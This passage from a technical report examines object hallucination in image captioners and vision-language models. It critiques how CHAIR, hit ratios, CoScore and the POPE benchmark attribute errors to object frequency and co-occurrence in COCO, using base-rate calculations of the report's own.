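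The reference captions partly correct for this. If any of an image's five reference captions mentions a table or a desk, the code adds "dining table" to the objects in the image, and "table" in a model's caption is not counted as a hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues give this example as a reason for using both segmentations and reference captions. When they used either one alone, the measured hallucination rate rose for reasons unrelated to the models.

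Some false alarms remain. Suppose a photograph shows a cat beside a laptop on a desk, and all five human captions mention the cat and the laptop but not the desk. If a model writes "a cat next to a laptop on a desk", its caption is accurate, but CHAIR treats "desk" as "dining table" and counts a hallucinated object. The correction can also hide mistakes. If a human caption mentions the desk, a model can call it a dining table and CHAIR will not count an error.

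Later relabelling confirms that COCO's photographs contain tables other than dining tables. *COCO-Stuff* (Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2018) added labels for surfaces and background materials to the images, including a separate label for desks. Dataset Ninja's *COCO-Stuff 10K Dataset* also lists a "table" class alongside "dining table". Lin and colleagues found that even experts often disagreed about whether a category was present, sometimes because they understood the category differently.

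Rohrbach and colleagues do not break down the false alarms by category, so it is unknown how many of the hallucinated dining tables were real tables. A model would write "sitting on top of a table" about an object on a desk, a counter or a side table, and a person describing the object could easily leave that surface out. The category's first place in the ranking is therefore less secure than the general finding about furniture. Some other categories have similar problems. For instance, "computer" counts as "laptop", so a cat beside a desktop computer could add to the apparent link between cats and laptops.

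### Captions for unfamiliar pairs

If captioners learn which objects go together, they should do worse on photographs that combine objects in unfamiliar ways. The Robust split, which Lu and colleagues had designed for Neural Baby Talk, tests this by rearranging COCO's training and validation images. They listed the categories mentioned in each image's captions and counted how often each pair occurred. Starting with the rarest pairs, they moved images into the test set, while keeping at least half the instances of every category for training. The resulting split has 110,234 images for training, 3,915 for validation and 9,138 for testing. A model would train on many captions about cats and many about remote controls, but would not have to describe a cat with a remote control until the test.

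Rohrbach and colleagues trained captioners on this split and found that hallucination rose. The share of captions with a hallucinated object went from 8.4% on the Karpathy test set to 11.3% on the Robust one for TopDown, from 10.8% to 14.1% for Att2In, and from 15.4% to 21.3% for FC. Each rate rose by about a third, although the models differ widely in quality. Neural Baby Talk's rate fell from 7.4% to 6.2%, but the comparison is unfair because its detector had access to the test images during training.

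The rise would be expected if captioners replace unfamiliar combinations of objects with familiar ones. When an image shows a cat with an object that never appears with cats in the training captions, a model may instead name one that often does. Errors also matched the image classifier's predictions less closely on the Robust split than on the Karpathy split, and Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that language biases all the models heavily when the combinations are new.

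However, the two test sets contain different photographs, and scenes with rare combinations may be harder to describe for other reasons. A fairer test would caption the same photographs with two models, only one of which had trained on the rare pairs. Rohrbach and colleagues also tried a split in which certain objects, rather than pairs, were missing from the training captions. TopDown's rate rose to 12.1% on that split, slightly more than on the Robust split. New pairs are therefore not the only change that makes captioners hallucinate more, and some of the increase may come from testing a model on any material unlike its training data.

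Rohrbach and colleagues report that the objects the models invented on the Robust split often included animals, but give no other detail about them, such as whether they usually appear with the objects in the image. Lu and colleagues measured a different error, the failure to mention an unfamiliar pair of objects that the reference captions did mention. TopDown included both objects in 39.7% of cases. Neural Baby Talk did so in 42.4%, and in only 45.7% when the researchers gave it the correct objects and their locations. Even with perfect recognition, it therefore left out at least one object in more than half of cases. A short caption may reasonably omit an object, but detection errors alone don't explain how often the models failed to mention both.

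### Changing the pairs in the training captions

The Robust split changed both the object pairs a captioner saw in training and the test images. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2022), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, kept the test images fixed and altered the training captions. They argued that the systematic co-occurrence of objects in training images is the main cause of object hallucination. If so, making all object pairs about equally common should reduce hallucination.

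In "Let There Be a Clock on the Beach", Biten and colleagues worked with two captioners, UpDown (which Rohrbach and colleagues call TopDown-BB) and AoA, a newer model based on the transformer architecture. They first gave both models an extra input, a list of the names of the objects in the image. These names came from COCO's labels during training and from an object detector at test time. They then edited the training captions. For a photograph of a man holding a bat, they might replace "bat" with "toothbrush" in both the caption and the list of names, so that the model learned to write "A man is holding a toothbrush" even though the photograph still showed a bat. They also removed adjectives, because "small black" suits a cat but not a banana. The model trained on either the original or the edited caption, with equal probability.

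Biten and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the replacement. Suppose the caption mentions objects $o_i$ and $o_j$, and a new object $o_k$ is to take the place of $o_j$. With uniform sampling, each of the $N$ categories has the same chance:

$$P(o_k\mid o_i)=\frac{1}{N}$$

Inverse multinomial sampling favours objects that rarely accompany $o_i$. If $M_{ik}$ is the number of times $o_i$ and $o_k$ occur together, then

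$$P(o_k\mid o_i)\propto\frac{1}{\tilde M_{ik}},\qquad \tilde M_{ik}=\frac{M_{ik}}{\sum_k M_{ik}}$$

If people appeared with bats 3,000 times and with toothbrushes 300 times, a toothbrush would be ten times as likely a choice as a bat. Rare pairs could then become too common. Co-occurrence updating avoids this by adding 1 to $M_{ik}$ for the new pair and subtracting 1 from $M_{ij}$ for the old one after every replacement, so the counts move towards equality during training.

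The table shows CHAIR_s on the Karpathy test set after standard training. The last two columns use COCO's labels at test time instead of the detector's, so the list of names contains no detection errors.

| Training | UpDown | AoA | UpDown, correct labels | AoA, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1% | 9.1% | | |
| Object names added | 6.4% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Names and uniform sampling | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
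| Names and inverse multinomial sampling | 6.2% | 6.5% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Names and co-occurrence updating | 5.9% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the object names, which reduced UpDown's rate by 3.7 percentage points. The best sampling scheme reduced it by another 0.5 points, or about 25 captions out of 5,000. For AoA, the reductions were 2.0 and 0.9 points. Changing the pairs had a larger effect when the names were correct, cutting UpDown's remaining hallucinations by a fifth and AoA's by nearly two fifths. After CIDEr training, changing the pairs lowered UpDown's rate only from 5.9% to 5.8%.

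Even the small effects may not all be due to co-occurrence. When Biten and colleagues used co-occurrence updating without removing the adjectives, UpDown hallucinated in 6.5% of captions, no better than with the object names alone. They suggest that if the adjectives are kept, the model learns odd new links, such as one between "cute little" and broccoli. But without a model trained on simplified captions with their original objects, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the simpler wording.

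The photograph still shows a bat while the caption and the list both have "toothbrush", so a model can only get the caption right by following the list. The training could therefore reduce hallucination by teaching the model to copy object names, even if its associations between objects stayed the same. Biten and colleagues tested what the models relied on by removing one input at a time. Weaker associations should have reduced hallucination even with the visual features alone, but UpDown hallucinated in 9.2% of captions after training on unaltered pairs and 9.8% after training with co-occurrence updating.

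Removing the visual features and leaving the correct object names produced the opposite result. UpDown trained on unaltered COCO pairs hallucinated an object in 35.7% of captions, even though it had an accurate list of the objects present. Changing the training captions through co-occurrence updating roughly halved this rate, to 17.1%. The improvement may reflect closer copying of the list as well as weaker associations between objects.

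Biten and colleagues also looked separately at the 23.6% of test images with object pairs that occur together fewer than 200 times in COCO. The original UpDown hallucinated in 12.0% of these captions and AoA in 10.7%, both above their overall rates. This agrees with the results on the Robust split, and here the same trained models captioned both the rare and the common pairs. With detector labels, co-occurrence updating lowered UpDown's rate on the rare pairs by only about 0.3 points beyond the effect of the object names, less than it did overall. With correct labels, the reduction was 1.5 points on the rare pairs and 0.9 overall.

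Editing COCO's captions changed how often captioners hallucinated, which supports the view that they learn part of their bias from the dataset. The result does not establish the underlying theory's claim that co-occurrence is the main cause. Biten and colleagues also do not report which objects the captioners stopped hallucinating. If co-occurrence was responsible, hallucinations should have fallen most for objects that often appear with others in the image, such as tables near chairs, but the overall CHAIR scores do not measure this.

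## The 2023 finding that frequent and co-occurring objects are hallucinated most

Captioning models from 2018 to 2022 learned to describe images mostly from COCO's captions. By 2023, developers were joining image encoders to large language models already trained on large amounts of text, so the new models could also draw on that text for what to expect in a scene. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that these models still tend to hallucinate objects that are frequent in COCO and objects that often appear with something in the image. The paper also introduced POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, in which the harder questions are about these two kinds of object.

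### The models and the two hypotheses

Li and colleagues tested five models: mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA, MultiModal-GPT, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Each combines an image encoder with a language model of 7 or 13 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on visual instruction data. The researchers randomly sampled 2,000 images from COCO's validation set, asked the models to caption them and scored the captions with CHAIR, which counts only objects in COCO's eighty categories.

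Most of the new models did worse than older, smaller ones. When the prompt asked for a short caption, LLaVA hallucinated an object in 32.7% of its captions, compared with 8.8% to 13.0% for four earlier models. When the prompt asked for a "brief description" instead, mPLUG-Owl's captions grew from an average of 36 words to 99, and the share with a hallucinated object rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP's captions were only about eight words long with either prompt, and fewer than 4% of them contained a hallucinated object.

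Li and colleagues suspected that the instruction data made hallucination worse. Text-only language models had written much of it, so it could describe things that were not in the images. Developers had also built most of these datasets from COCO, which would pass on COCO's uneven mix of objects. This second point led to two hypotheses:

1. Models tend to hallucinate objects that appear frequently in the visual instruction data.
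2. Models tend to hallucinate objects that frequently co-occur with the objects in the image. A laptop, for instance, might prompt a model to add a mouse and a keyboard.

The researchers tested these hypotheses on four of the models, leaving out InstructBLIP because it had hallucinated in only about 70 of its 2,000 captions. For each model, they plotted how often it hallucinated each of COCO's ten most frequent objects. They also plotted how often, in images containing a dining table, it hallucinated each of the ten objects that most often appear with one. In both charts, the counts fell as the objects became less frequent.

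### How the hit ratios work

To put a number on the pattern, Li and colleagues defined two hit ratios. The first measures the share of a caption's hallucinated objects that belong to the $k$ most frequent COCO categories, averaged over images:

$$\text{HR}_A@k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{Hit}@k(i)}{\text{Hallucinated}(i)}$$

Here $\text{Hallucinated}(i)$ is the number of hallucinated objects in the caption of image $i$, and $\text{Hit}@k(i)$ is the number of those that are among the top $k$. The second ratio does the same for the $k$ categories that most often co-occur with a chosen object $o$:

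$$\text{HR}_C@k(o)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\text{Hit}@k(i,o)}{\text{Hallucinated}(i)}$$

This average presumably covers the $m$ images that contain $o$. A caption with no hallucinated objects would give zero divided by zero, so both averages must exclude such captions.

Suppose one caption contains a hallucinated chair, cup and vase, and another contains only a hallucinated kite. Chairs and cups are in COCO's top ten, so the first caption scores 2/3 and the second scores 0, which makes HR_A@10 equal to 1/3. Pooling the errors gives 1/2, because two of the four hallucinated objects are in the top ten. The results differ because the hit ratio weights captions equally, rather than errors.

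The table shows the hit ratios for the top ten.

| Model | HR_A@10 | HR_C@10, dining table | HR_C@10, chair | HR_C@10, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| LLaVA | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

On average, about half of a caption's hallucinated objects came from the ten most frequent categories, and more than half came from the ten categories that most often co-occur with the chosen object. Widening the list to thirty categories raised HR_A to between 0.67 and 0.75, and HR_C for dining tables to between 0.83 and 0.91.

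Li and colleagues also pooled each model's hallucinated objects across captions. The ten most frequent categories made up 43.1% of these objects for MultiModal-GPT, 45.0% for MiniGPT-4, 48.5% for LLaVA and 56.9% for mPLUG-Owl. Each share is within 2.4 percentage points of that model's hit ratio, so a few captions full of errors cannot explain the result.

### What a model that ignored the image would score

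The ten categories are one eighth of COCO's list but account for 43% to 57% of the errors. That gap does not by itself show a strong preference, because frequent categories would account for more errors even if a model did not use the image. Li and colleagues do not compare their shares with the share expected from frequency alone. The estimates below were calculated for this report from published counts and are not results from their paper.

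The program described earlier, which ignores the image and mentions each category $c$ at its image frequency $p_c$, hallucinates that category with probability $p_c(1-p_c)$. The share of its errors that fall on $c$ is

$$\text{share}(c)=\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{80}p_j(1-p_j)}$$

With Dataset Ninja's image counts, the values of $p_c(1-p_c)$ for the ten most frequent categories add up to 0.876, so the program would hallucinate an average of 0.876 objects from these categories per caption.

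The total for the other seventy categories depends on the average number of categories per image, which equals the sum of all the $p_c$. COCO's makers reported an average of 3.5, which would put the top-ten share at about 29%. However, that figure appears to cover the full collection with all ninety-one categories. The average for the eighty released categories is probably lower, and if it were 3.0, the share would be about 34%. Even if each of the other seventy were as frequent as "bench", the tenth category, the share would still be 22%.

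| Source of the errors | Share in the ten most frequent categories |
|---|---|
| Program that names all categories equally often | about 11.5% |
| Program that names categories at their COCO frequency | about 29% to 34% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 43.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.0% |
| LLaVA | 48.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 56.9% |

The first program's share is slightly below one eighth because frequent objects are absent from fewer images, which leaves fewer chances to hallucinate them.

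Category frequency alone therefore accounts for a large part of the finding. LLaVA's share is 37 points above that of the program that names all categories equally often, and the base rate explains roughly half of that gap. For the four models, the ratio of top-ten errors to all other errors is about 6 to 10 times what equal naming would produce, but only about 1.5 to 3.3 times what the base rate would produce.

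The calculation assumes that the 2,000 test images resemble COCO as a whole, that the labels are complete and that a caption mentions each category at most once. It also treats image frequency as the rate at which a model would mention an object, although captions leave out much of what a photograph contains. The person category matters most here because it contributes more than a quarter of the top ten's total. If models rarely hallucinated people, perhaps because they recognise them well, a fairer base rate would exclude them and fall to between 22% and 27%, leaving a larger excess to explain.

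An excess over the base rate means that frequent objects appear as errors more often than their frequency alone would predict. One possible reason is that models name common objects more often than they occur. A program that ignored the image and always chose the ten most likely objects, instead of naming each at its natural rate, would make all of its errors in the top ten. Language models often generate text by favouring the most likely words, which could produce a milder version of this effect.

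The scene may also lead models to hallucinate objects. If a model adds a chair or a cup because it recognises a meal, the overall frequency of those objects matters only indirectly.

Some of the excess may not be hallucination. *RePOPE* (2025), a re-examination of the COCO labels behind POPE, found that annotators had missed people in the background or behind glass, and chairs partly hidden by a tennis player. A model that mentions such a person or chair is marked wrong unless one of the image's reference captions also mentions it. Missed labels could be quite common. If COCO's labels are 83% complete, as the Open Images team reported, a photograph with three labelled categories has on average about 0.6 more that annotators missed. Many of these will be too small or obscure for a model to mention, but a hundred-word caption has room for background objects, and people and chairs are often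 in the background.

Outside the top ten categories, frequency predicts the errors much less well. The pooled shares for each group of ten categories, from most to least frequent, are as follows.

| Frequency rank | mPLUG-Owl | LLaVA | MultiModal-GPT | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 56.9% | 48.5% | 43.1% | 45.0% |
| 11–20 | 10.9% | 11.8% | 13.1% | 10.2% |
| 21–30 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 12.7% | 15.5% |
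| 31–40 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| 41–50 | 10.5% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| 51–80 | 9.6% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |

All four models made more errors in some lower group of ten than in a higher one, which the program that names categories at their frequency could never do. MiniGPT-4 hallucinated the categories ranked 21 to 30 about one and a half times as often as those ranked 11 to 20. The other three hallucinated the categories ranked 41 to 50 more than twice as often as those ranked 31 to 40, and for mPLUG-Owl the ratio was four. Some objects must be easy to hallucinate for reasons other than how many COCO images contain them, such as their appearance or the scenes they belong to. The finding that models hallucinate frequent objects is therefore mainly about the ten most frequent categories.

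### Frequent objects and frequent companions

The second hypothesis, about co-occurrence, has a similar problem, because many of the objects that appear with dining tables are common throughout COCO. Li and colleagues ranked co-occurring objects by how often they appear with a given object, without correcting for how common they are overall, as lift would. No category outside COCO's top ten appears in more than 5,805 images, so people would need to appear in only 47% of the 12,338 images with a dining table to outrank all seventy of those categories. Chairs, cups, bottles and bowls almost certainly rank high too, because they are used with tables at meals.

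Five categories are therefore very likely to be on both lists. A model cannot hallucinate a dining table in an image that contains one, so only nine of the ten most frequent categories can be errors in these images. People, chairs, cups, bottles and bowls would account for about 70% of the errors on those nine for the program that ignores the image. The two lists therefore overlap heavily in the objects that account for most of these errors. If a model adds a cup to a photograph of a table, the error supports both hypotheses.

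Objects that appear on only one of the two lists are useful for separating frequency from co-occurrence. Forks and spoons are much less frequent than cars in COCO but probably appear with tables far more often. If a model often hallucinated forks in images with tables but hardly ever hallucinated cars there, co-occurrence would be a better explanation than frequency. Comparing how often a model hallucinates forks in images with and without a table would also help. HR_C can't be used for that comparison because it is calculated only from images that contain the chosen object.

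The base rate still sets a rough limit. The program that ignores the image cannot make many more errors on any ten categories than it does on the ten most frequent, so its HR_C could not be much more than a third, whichever co-occurring objects are on the list. The models scored between 0.56 and 0.66 for dining tables, which is clearly higher, but a model that exaggerated the frequency of people, chairs and cups in every photograph would also exceed the limit.

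The car results are better evidence for co-occurrence, although Li and colleagues put them in an appendix and give them little attention. Chairs, dining tables, cups, bottles and bowls make up half of COCO's ten most common objects, but probably few or none of them are among the ten objects that appear most often with cars. A model that hallucinated the same common objects in every image would therefore score lower on HR_C@10 for cars. Instead, all four models scored higher for cars, at 0.60 to 0.76, than for dining tables or chairs. In images with cars, the models seem to have hallucinated mostly objects found on streets.

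That would fit a model that associates cars with trucks and traffic lights, but also one that recognises the street itself, or one that confuses similar objects. If annotators labelled a vehicle as a car and the model calls it a truck, CHAIR counts a hallucinated truck in an image with a car, which is what the second hypothesis predicts. *RePOPE* gives a related case, an airport vehicle that counts as a "car" under some definitions but not others. Confusion between vehicles could therefore raise the hit ratio for cars even if the model has learned no link between objects.

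The co-occurrence results also come from few errors. About one COCO image in ten contains a dining table, so a sample of 2,000 would include only about 200. Li and colleagues report that the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables made up 64% of MiniGPT-4's errors in these images. The cumulative shares they give for MiniGPT-4 are all multiples of 2%, which is what 50 errors would produce. If there were 50, the margin of error on the 64% would be about 13 points. The percentages for the other models fit totals of about 145 errors for LLaVA, 157 for MultiModal-GPT and 326 for mPLUG-Owl, or multiples of these. The general pattern probably holds, but small differences between the models aren't meaningful.

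### COCO's counts and the models' own training data

The first hypothesis is about objects that are frequent in the visual instruction data, but Li and colleagues counted how often objects appear in COCO. They argue that the distributions should be similar because developers had built most of the instruction datasets from COCO. This is a reasonable approximation, but each model had its own instruction data, and written instructions and answers don't mention every object in an image. A description of a meal might mention the food but not the chairs. The results therefore show that COCO's counts partly predict the errors, but not that the instruction data caused them.

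A more direct test would count the objects mentioned in each model's instruction data and check whether those counts predicted that model's errors better than COCO's counts did. If the instruction data were responsible, a model whose data mentioned cups more often than chairs should hallucinate more cups, and a model whose data did the reverse should hallucinate more chairs. If both models hallucinated the same objects in the same order of frequency, a shared influence would be more likely, such as the test images or the language models' training text.

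MiniGPT-4 comes closest to such a contrast. Li and colleagues note that its instruction data comes only from image captions, while LLaVA trained on 158,000 visual instructions that include complex questions. LLaVA's instructions use COCO images, whereas MiniGPT-4's captioned images came from a different collection, gathered from the web. If instruction data built from COCO caused the bias towards COCO's frequent objects, MiniGPT-4 should have shown less of it. Its HR_A@10 was 0.461, almost the same as LLaVA's 0.462. Their hit ratios for objects that often appear with dining tables were also close, at 0.560 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.563 for LLaVA.

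However, MiniGPT-4 was also indirectly exposed to COCO, because its developers took its image-processing components from BLIP-2, an earlier model whose pre-training data included COCO. COCO was only a small part of that data, which had well over a hundred million images, but it may still have affected MiniGPT-4. The comparison is between a model fine-tuned heavily on COCO images and one with lighter, earlier exposure, so it can't show how a model with no exposure would behave.

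The similar hit ratios suggest that about 46% of a model's errors can fall in COCO's top ten without fine-tuning on COCO images. General exposure to photographs and text could be enough, since people, chairs and tables are common outside COCO too. The scoring also makes the two models' ratios more similar, because CHAIR ignores any hallucinated object that is not on COCO's list. Even with similar ratios, the models may have hallucinated different objects within the top ten, with one adding mostly people and the other mostly tables.

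The two models differed far more in how often they hallucinated. When asked for a brief description, MiniGPT-4 hallucinated in 31.5% of its captions and LLaVA in 62.7%, although MiniGPT-4's captions were longer, averaging 116 words to LLaVA's 91. The instruction data may therefore have affected the number of errors more than the kinds of object involved. But the models also used different image encoders and language models, so the difference cannot be attributed to the instruction data alone.

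### CoScore and the length of captions

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the role of co-occurrence in another way. Where Li and colleagues asked which objects were hallucinated beside a table, they gave each caption a co-occurrence score, CoScore, and asked whether captions with hallucinations score higher:

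$$\text{CoScore}_s=\sum_{i=1}^{n_h}\ \sum_{\substack{j=1\\ o_j\neq o_i}}^{n_r+n_h}\frac{|S(o_i)\cap S(o_j)|}{|S(o_i)|+|S(o_j)|}$$

In caption $s$, $n_h$ is the number of hallucinated objects and $n_r$ the number of real ones. $S(o)$ is the set of descriptions that mention object $o$. The formula pairs each hallucinated object with every other object in the caption and adds up the scores of the pairs. A pair scores 0 if no description mentions both objects, and 0.5 if every description that mentions either object mentions both.

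Zhou and colleagues analyzed MiniGPT-4's captions of 5,000 images from COCO's 2014 training set, counting only objects in COCO's eighty categories. Captions with hallucinations tended to have higher co-occurrence scores than captions without, and they concluded that co-occurrence is associated with hallucination.

As written, though, the formula guarantees this result. The outer sum covers only hallucinated objects, so a caption without any scores zero. Since Zhou and colleagues compare the distributions of scores in both groups, they presumably used a different sum for the captions without hallucinations, perhaps one over all the objects mentioned.

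That version would tend to give higher totals to captions that name more objects. A caption that names $n$ objects has $n(n-1)$ terms in the sum, so one with three objects has 6 terms and one with eight has 56. If every pair scored 0.05, the totals would be 0.3 and 2.8, even though the objects in the longer caption were no more closely linked. The printed formula has the same fault when it is used to compare captions that contain hallucinations. One hallucinated object among three gives 2 terms, while two among eight give 14.

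Longer captions also have more chances to include a mistake, as mPLUG-Owl's results with the two prompts illustrate. Captions with hallucinations therefore tend to name more objects, which tends to raise their CoScores even if co-occurrence has no effect. *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* reports that existing methods give inconsistent results when different sets of instructions produce descriptions of very different lengths. Dividing CoScore by the number of pairs would remove the direct effect of length. It would be better still to compare the hallucinated and real objects within one caption, to see whether the hallucinated ones have stronger links to the other objects.

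Category frequency affects CoScore too. Suppose two objects appear independently, in shares $p$ and $q$ of the descriptions. The score of the pair is then

$$\frac{pq}{p+q}$$

which rises as either object becomes more common. At COCO's image frequencies, an unrelated person and chair would score 0.09. Two unrelated objects that each appear in 3% of descriptions would score only 0.015. If an object at 3% never appeared without a person, as is nearly true of skis, the pair would score about 0.05, less than the unrelated person and chair. CoScore does reward strong links between objects that are similarly common. If half of all descriptions with a fork also mentioned a spoon, and each appeared in 3% of descriptions, the pair would score 0.25. But a high total can come from frequent objects, real links or a long caption, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

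If the descriptions in $S(o)$ are MiniGPT-4's own captions, the co-occurrence counts also include hallucinated objects. If the model often hallucinated chairs beside tables, the counts would show the two occurring together often, which would then seem to explain the hallucinated chairs. Counts from separate, human-written captions would avoid this.

Zhou and colleagues offer a mathematical argument as well. They model a simple classifier that detects two objects and uses its evidence for the first when it decides about the second. Their theorem states that the classifier makes fewer errors on the second object if a smaller fraction $\rho$ of the training examples contain both. After cancelling a factor of $\rho$, the error rate that they reach in the proof is approximately

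$$\Phi\left(-\frac{A}{\sqrt{A+\dfrac{2d}{N\rho}}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $A$ measures how clearly the features indicate the two objects, $d$ is the number of features and $N$ is the number of training examples. The error rate given by this expression falls as $\rho$ rises, because a larger $\rho$ makes the denominator smaller and the number inside $\Phi$ more negative. With $A=1$ and $2d/N=1$, raising $\rho$ from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces the error from about 33% to 28%. The proof concludes that the expression rises with $\rho$, so the formula as printed contradicts the theorem. The model also assumes that each object is present half the time, so it could not separate co-occurrence from frequency even if the formula were correct.

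The most practical evidence in the paper comes from LURE, a method for correcting captions. Zhou and colleagues trained a second model to rewrite captions that contain hallucinations. To create training examples, they had GPT-3.5 add objects to accurate captions, including objects likely to appear in the same scene. They also replaced objects with a placeholder if the captioning model was unsure about them or they came late in the caption. LURE reduced the share of MiniGPT-4's captions with a hallucinated object from 26.8% to 19.7%. Without the added co-occurring objects, the share was 22.6%, so including them seems to have helped. But the share of object mentions that were hallucinated was 4.9% either way.

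This modestly supports the idea that models add objects that plausibly accompany those in an image. It has little to do with the object pairs in COCO, because GPT-3.5 selected the added objects using general associations between objects. Zhou and colleagues deliberately avoided co-occurrence counts from any particular dataset because those counts might be biased.

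## How the POPE questions and labels depend on COCO

Unlike the hit ratios, which come from captions, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) uses yes-or-no questions. Models make more mistakes on questions about frequent or co-occurring objects, which Li and colleagues take as further support for their two hypotheses. But COCO supplies POPE's images, most of its labels and the counts used to choose which objects to ask about.

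### How POPE chooses its questions

Li and colleagues randomly selected 500 images from COCO's validation set, each with more than three labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each one. Three ask about objects on the image's list of labels, so the correct answer is yes. The other three are negative questions, about objects that are not on the list. There are three schemes for choosing them:

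- Random questions are about any three of the absent categories.
- Popular questions are about the three most frequent categories that are absent.
- Adversarial questions are about absent categories that often co-occur with the objects in the image.

This produces three sets of 3,000 questions. The images and the questions whose correct answer is "yes" are the same in each set, apart from a misspelling of "image" in some adversarial questions, so any real difference in scores comes from the questions whose correct answer is "no".

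The table gives the negative questions for three of the images.

| Objects in the yes questions | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboard, person, skis | Car, sandwich, couch | Dining table, car, chair | Backpack, car, dog |
| Person, spoon, fork | Traffic light, bird, truck | Dining table, car, chair | Car, cup, dining table |
| Sink, toothbrush, bottle | Giraffe, person, umbrella | Person, dining table, car | Person, cup, dining table |

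The first photograph in Li and colleagues' question files is labelled with a snowboard, a person and skis. The absent objects in the random set are a car, a sandwich and a couch. The popular set uses the three most frequent categories after "person", which is excluded because the photograph contains one. In the adversarial set, the order of the questions suggests that one absent object was chosen for its co-occurrence with each labelled object: a backpack for the snowboard, a car for the person and a dog for the skis. The car question appears in all three sets, so a model that wrongly answers yes to it makes an error in each.

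### How few categories the popular questions cover

The popular scheme rarely selects categories far down the frequency list. It can select the eighth category only if the image contains at least five of the seven more frequent ones. The first 58 images in the question files have 174 negative questions under each scheme.

| Category | Popular questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dining table | 46 | 26 |
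| Chair | 44 | 6 |
| Car | 43 | 30 |
| Cup | 21 | 11 |
| Person | 15 | 14 |
| Bottle | 2 | 6 |
| Backpack | 2 | 5 |
| Handbag | 1 | 10 |
| 26 other categories | 0 | 66 |

Three categories account for 76% of the popular questions, and five account for 97%. The full set has 1,500 negative questions, but if the other images are similar, most of them test the same five categories.

Dining tables rank above chairs and cars here, although Dataset Ninja counts slightly fewer images with dining tables than with either of the others. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues collected each image's objects from the human captions as well as the segmentations, following CHAIR's approach, which counts any "table" or "desk" as a dining table. The most common subject of POPE's popular questions is therefore a category that was already hard to score in captions.

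The popular scheme also makes the correct answer correlate with the object category. In these 58 images, the correct answer is no for 46 of the 51 questions about dining tables and 44 of the 47 about chairs. A program that answered no about tables, chairs, cars and cups, and yes about everything else, without using the image, would get 309 of the 348 questions right, or 88.8%. InstructBLIP, the best model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 81.4% on the full popular set. The comparison is unfair because the program's rule was chosen using the questions themselves. Still, a model can lose points for treating tables and chairs as common, which is reasonable for COCO photographs in general.

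### What the adversarial questions measure

The adversarial questions are more varied, covering 34 categories in the same 58 images. They still depend heavily on object frequency, because the scheme ranks co-occurring objects by raw counts rather than by lift, which adjusts for how common each object is.

Cars are the clearest case. Of the 58 images, 43 have no car on their list of labels. The adversarial questions include one about a car for all 30 of these images that contain a person and for none of the other 13. For example, there is a question about a car for a photograph of a person with a knife and a cake, because COCO has many photographs of people with cars. In every image with a yes question about a person, the negative question that follows it is about a car or a dining table, both among COCO's four most frequent categories.

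Some adversarial questions do ask about objects more closely associated with a labelled one, such as a cup in an image with a spoon or a traffic light in an image with a bus. A drop in accuracy from the popular set to the adversarial set is therefore better evidence for an effect of co-occurrence than a drop from the random set, since the popular and adversarial sets both include frequent objects. But many of these associated objects also look like the labelled one. All eleven questions about trucks are for images with a car, and all three about snowboards are for images with skis, so some errors may again come from confusing similar objects.

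### The 2023 scores

InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% on the random questions to 81.4% on the popular ones and 74.4% on the adversarial ones. The questions whose correct answer is yes barely change across the three sets, so the drop is easier to interpret as a rise in the share of questions that a model answered yes when the correct answer was no. The shares below are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Li and colleagues report.

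| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16.5% | 31.2% | 44.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.0% | 45.8% | 50.1% |
| LLaVA | 90.9% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 92.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the five models answered yes to almost every question, so their answers provide little information about which objects models hallucinate. POPE's main score, F1, partly hides this. F1 combines precision (the share of yes answers that are correct) and recall (the share of questions whose correct answer is yes that the model gets right). A program that always answers yes scores 66.7%, and LLaVA scored between 67.0% and 68.7%. Li and colleagues also present POPE as more stable than CHAIR because LLaVA's F1 hardly changed when they reworded the question, but that is unsurprising for a model that answers yes regardless of the question.

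The evidence for the pattern in 2023 therefore comes mainly from InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. InstructBLIP's share of false yes answers nearly doubled from random to popular questions and rose another 13 points for adversarial ones. MiniGPT-4's share rose similarly from random to popular questions, but only about four points more for adversarial ones.

A false yes is also a different kind of error from an invented object in a caption. InstructBLIP answered yes for 44.6% of the absent objects in the adversarial set, yet fewer than 4% of its captions contained a hallucinated object. Li and colleagues checked whether its captions and answers agree. InstructBLIP answered yes for all 664 objects it had mentioned in captions, and none of the 1,303 objects for which it answered no appeared in them. This check does not show how many of the objects it wrongly answered yes for would appear in a caption,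 though its captions suggest that very few would.

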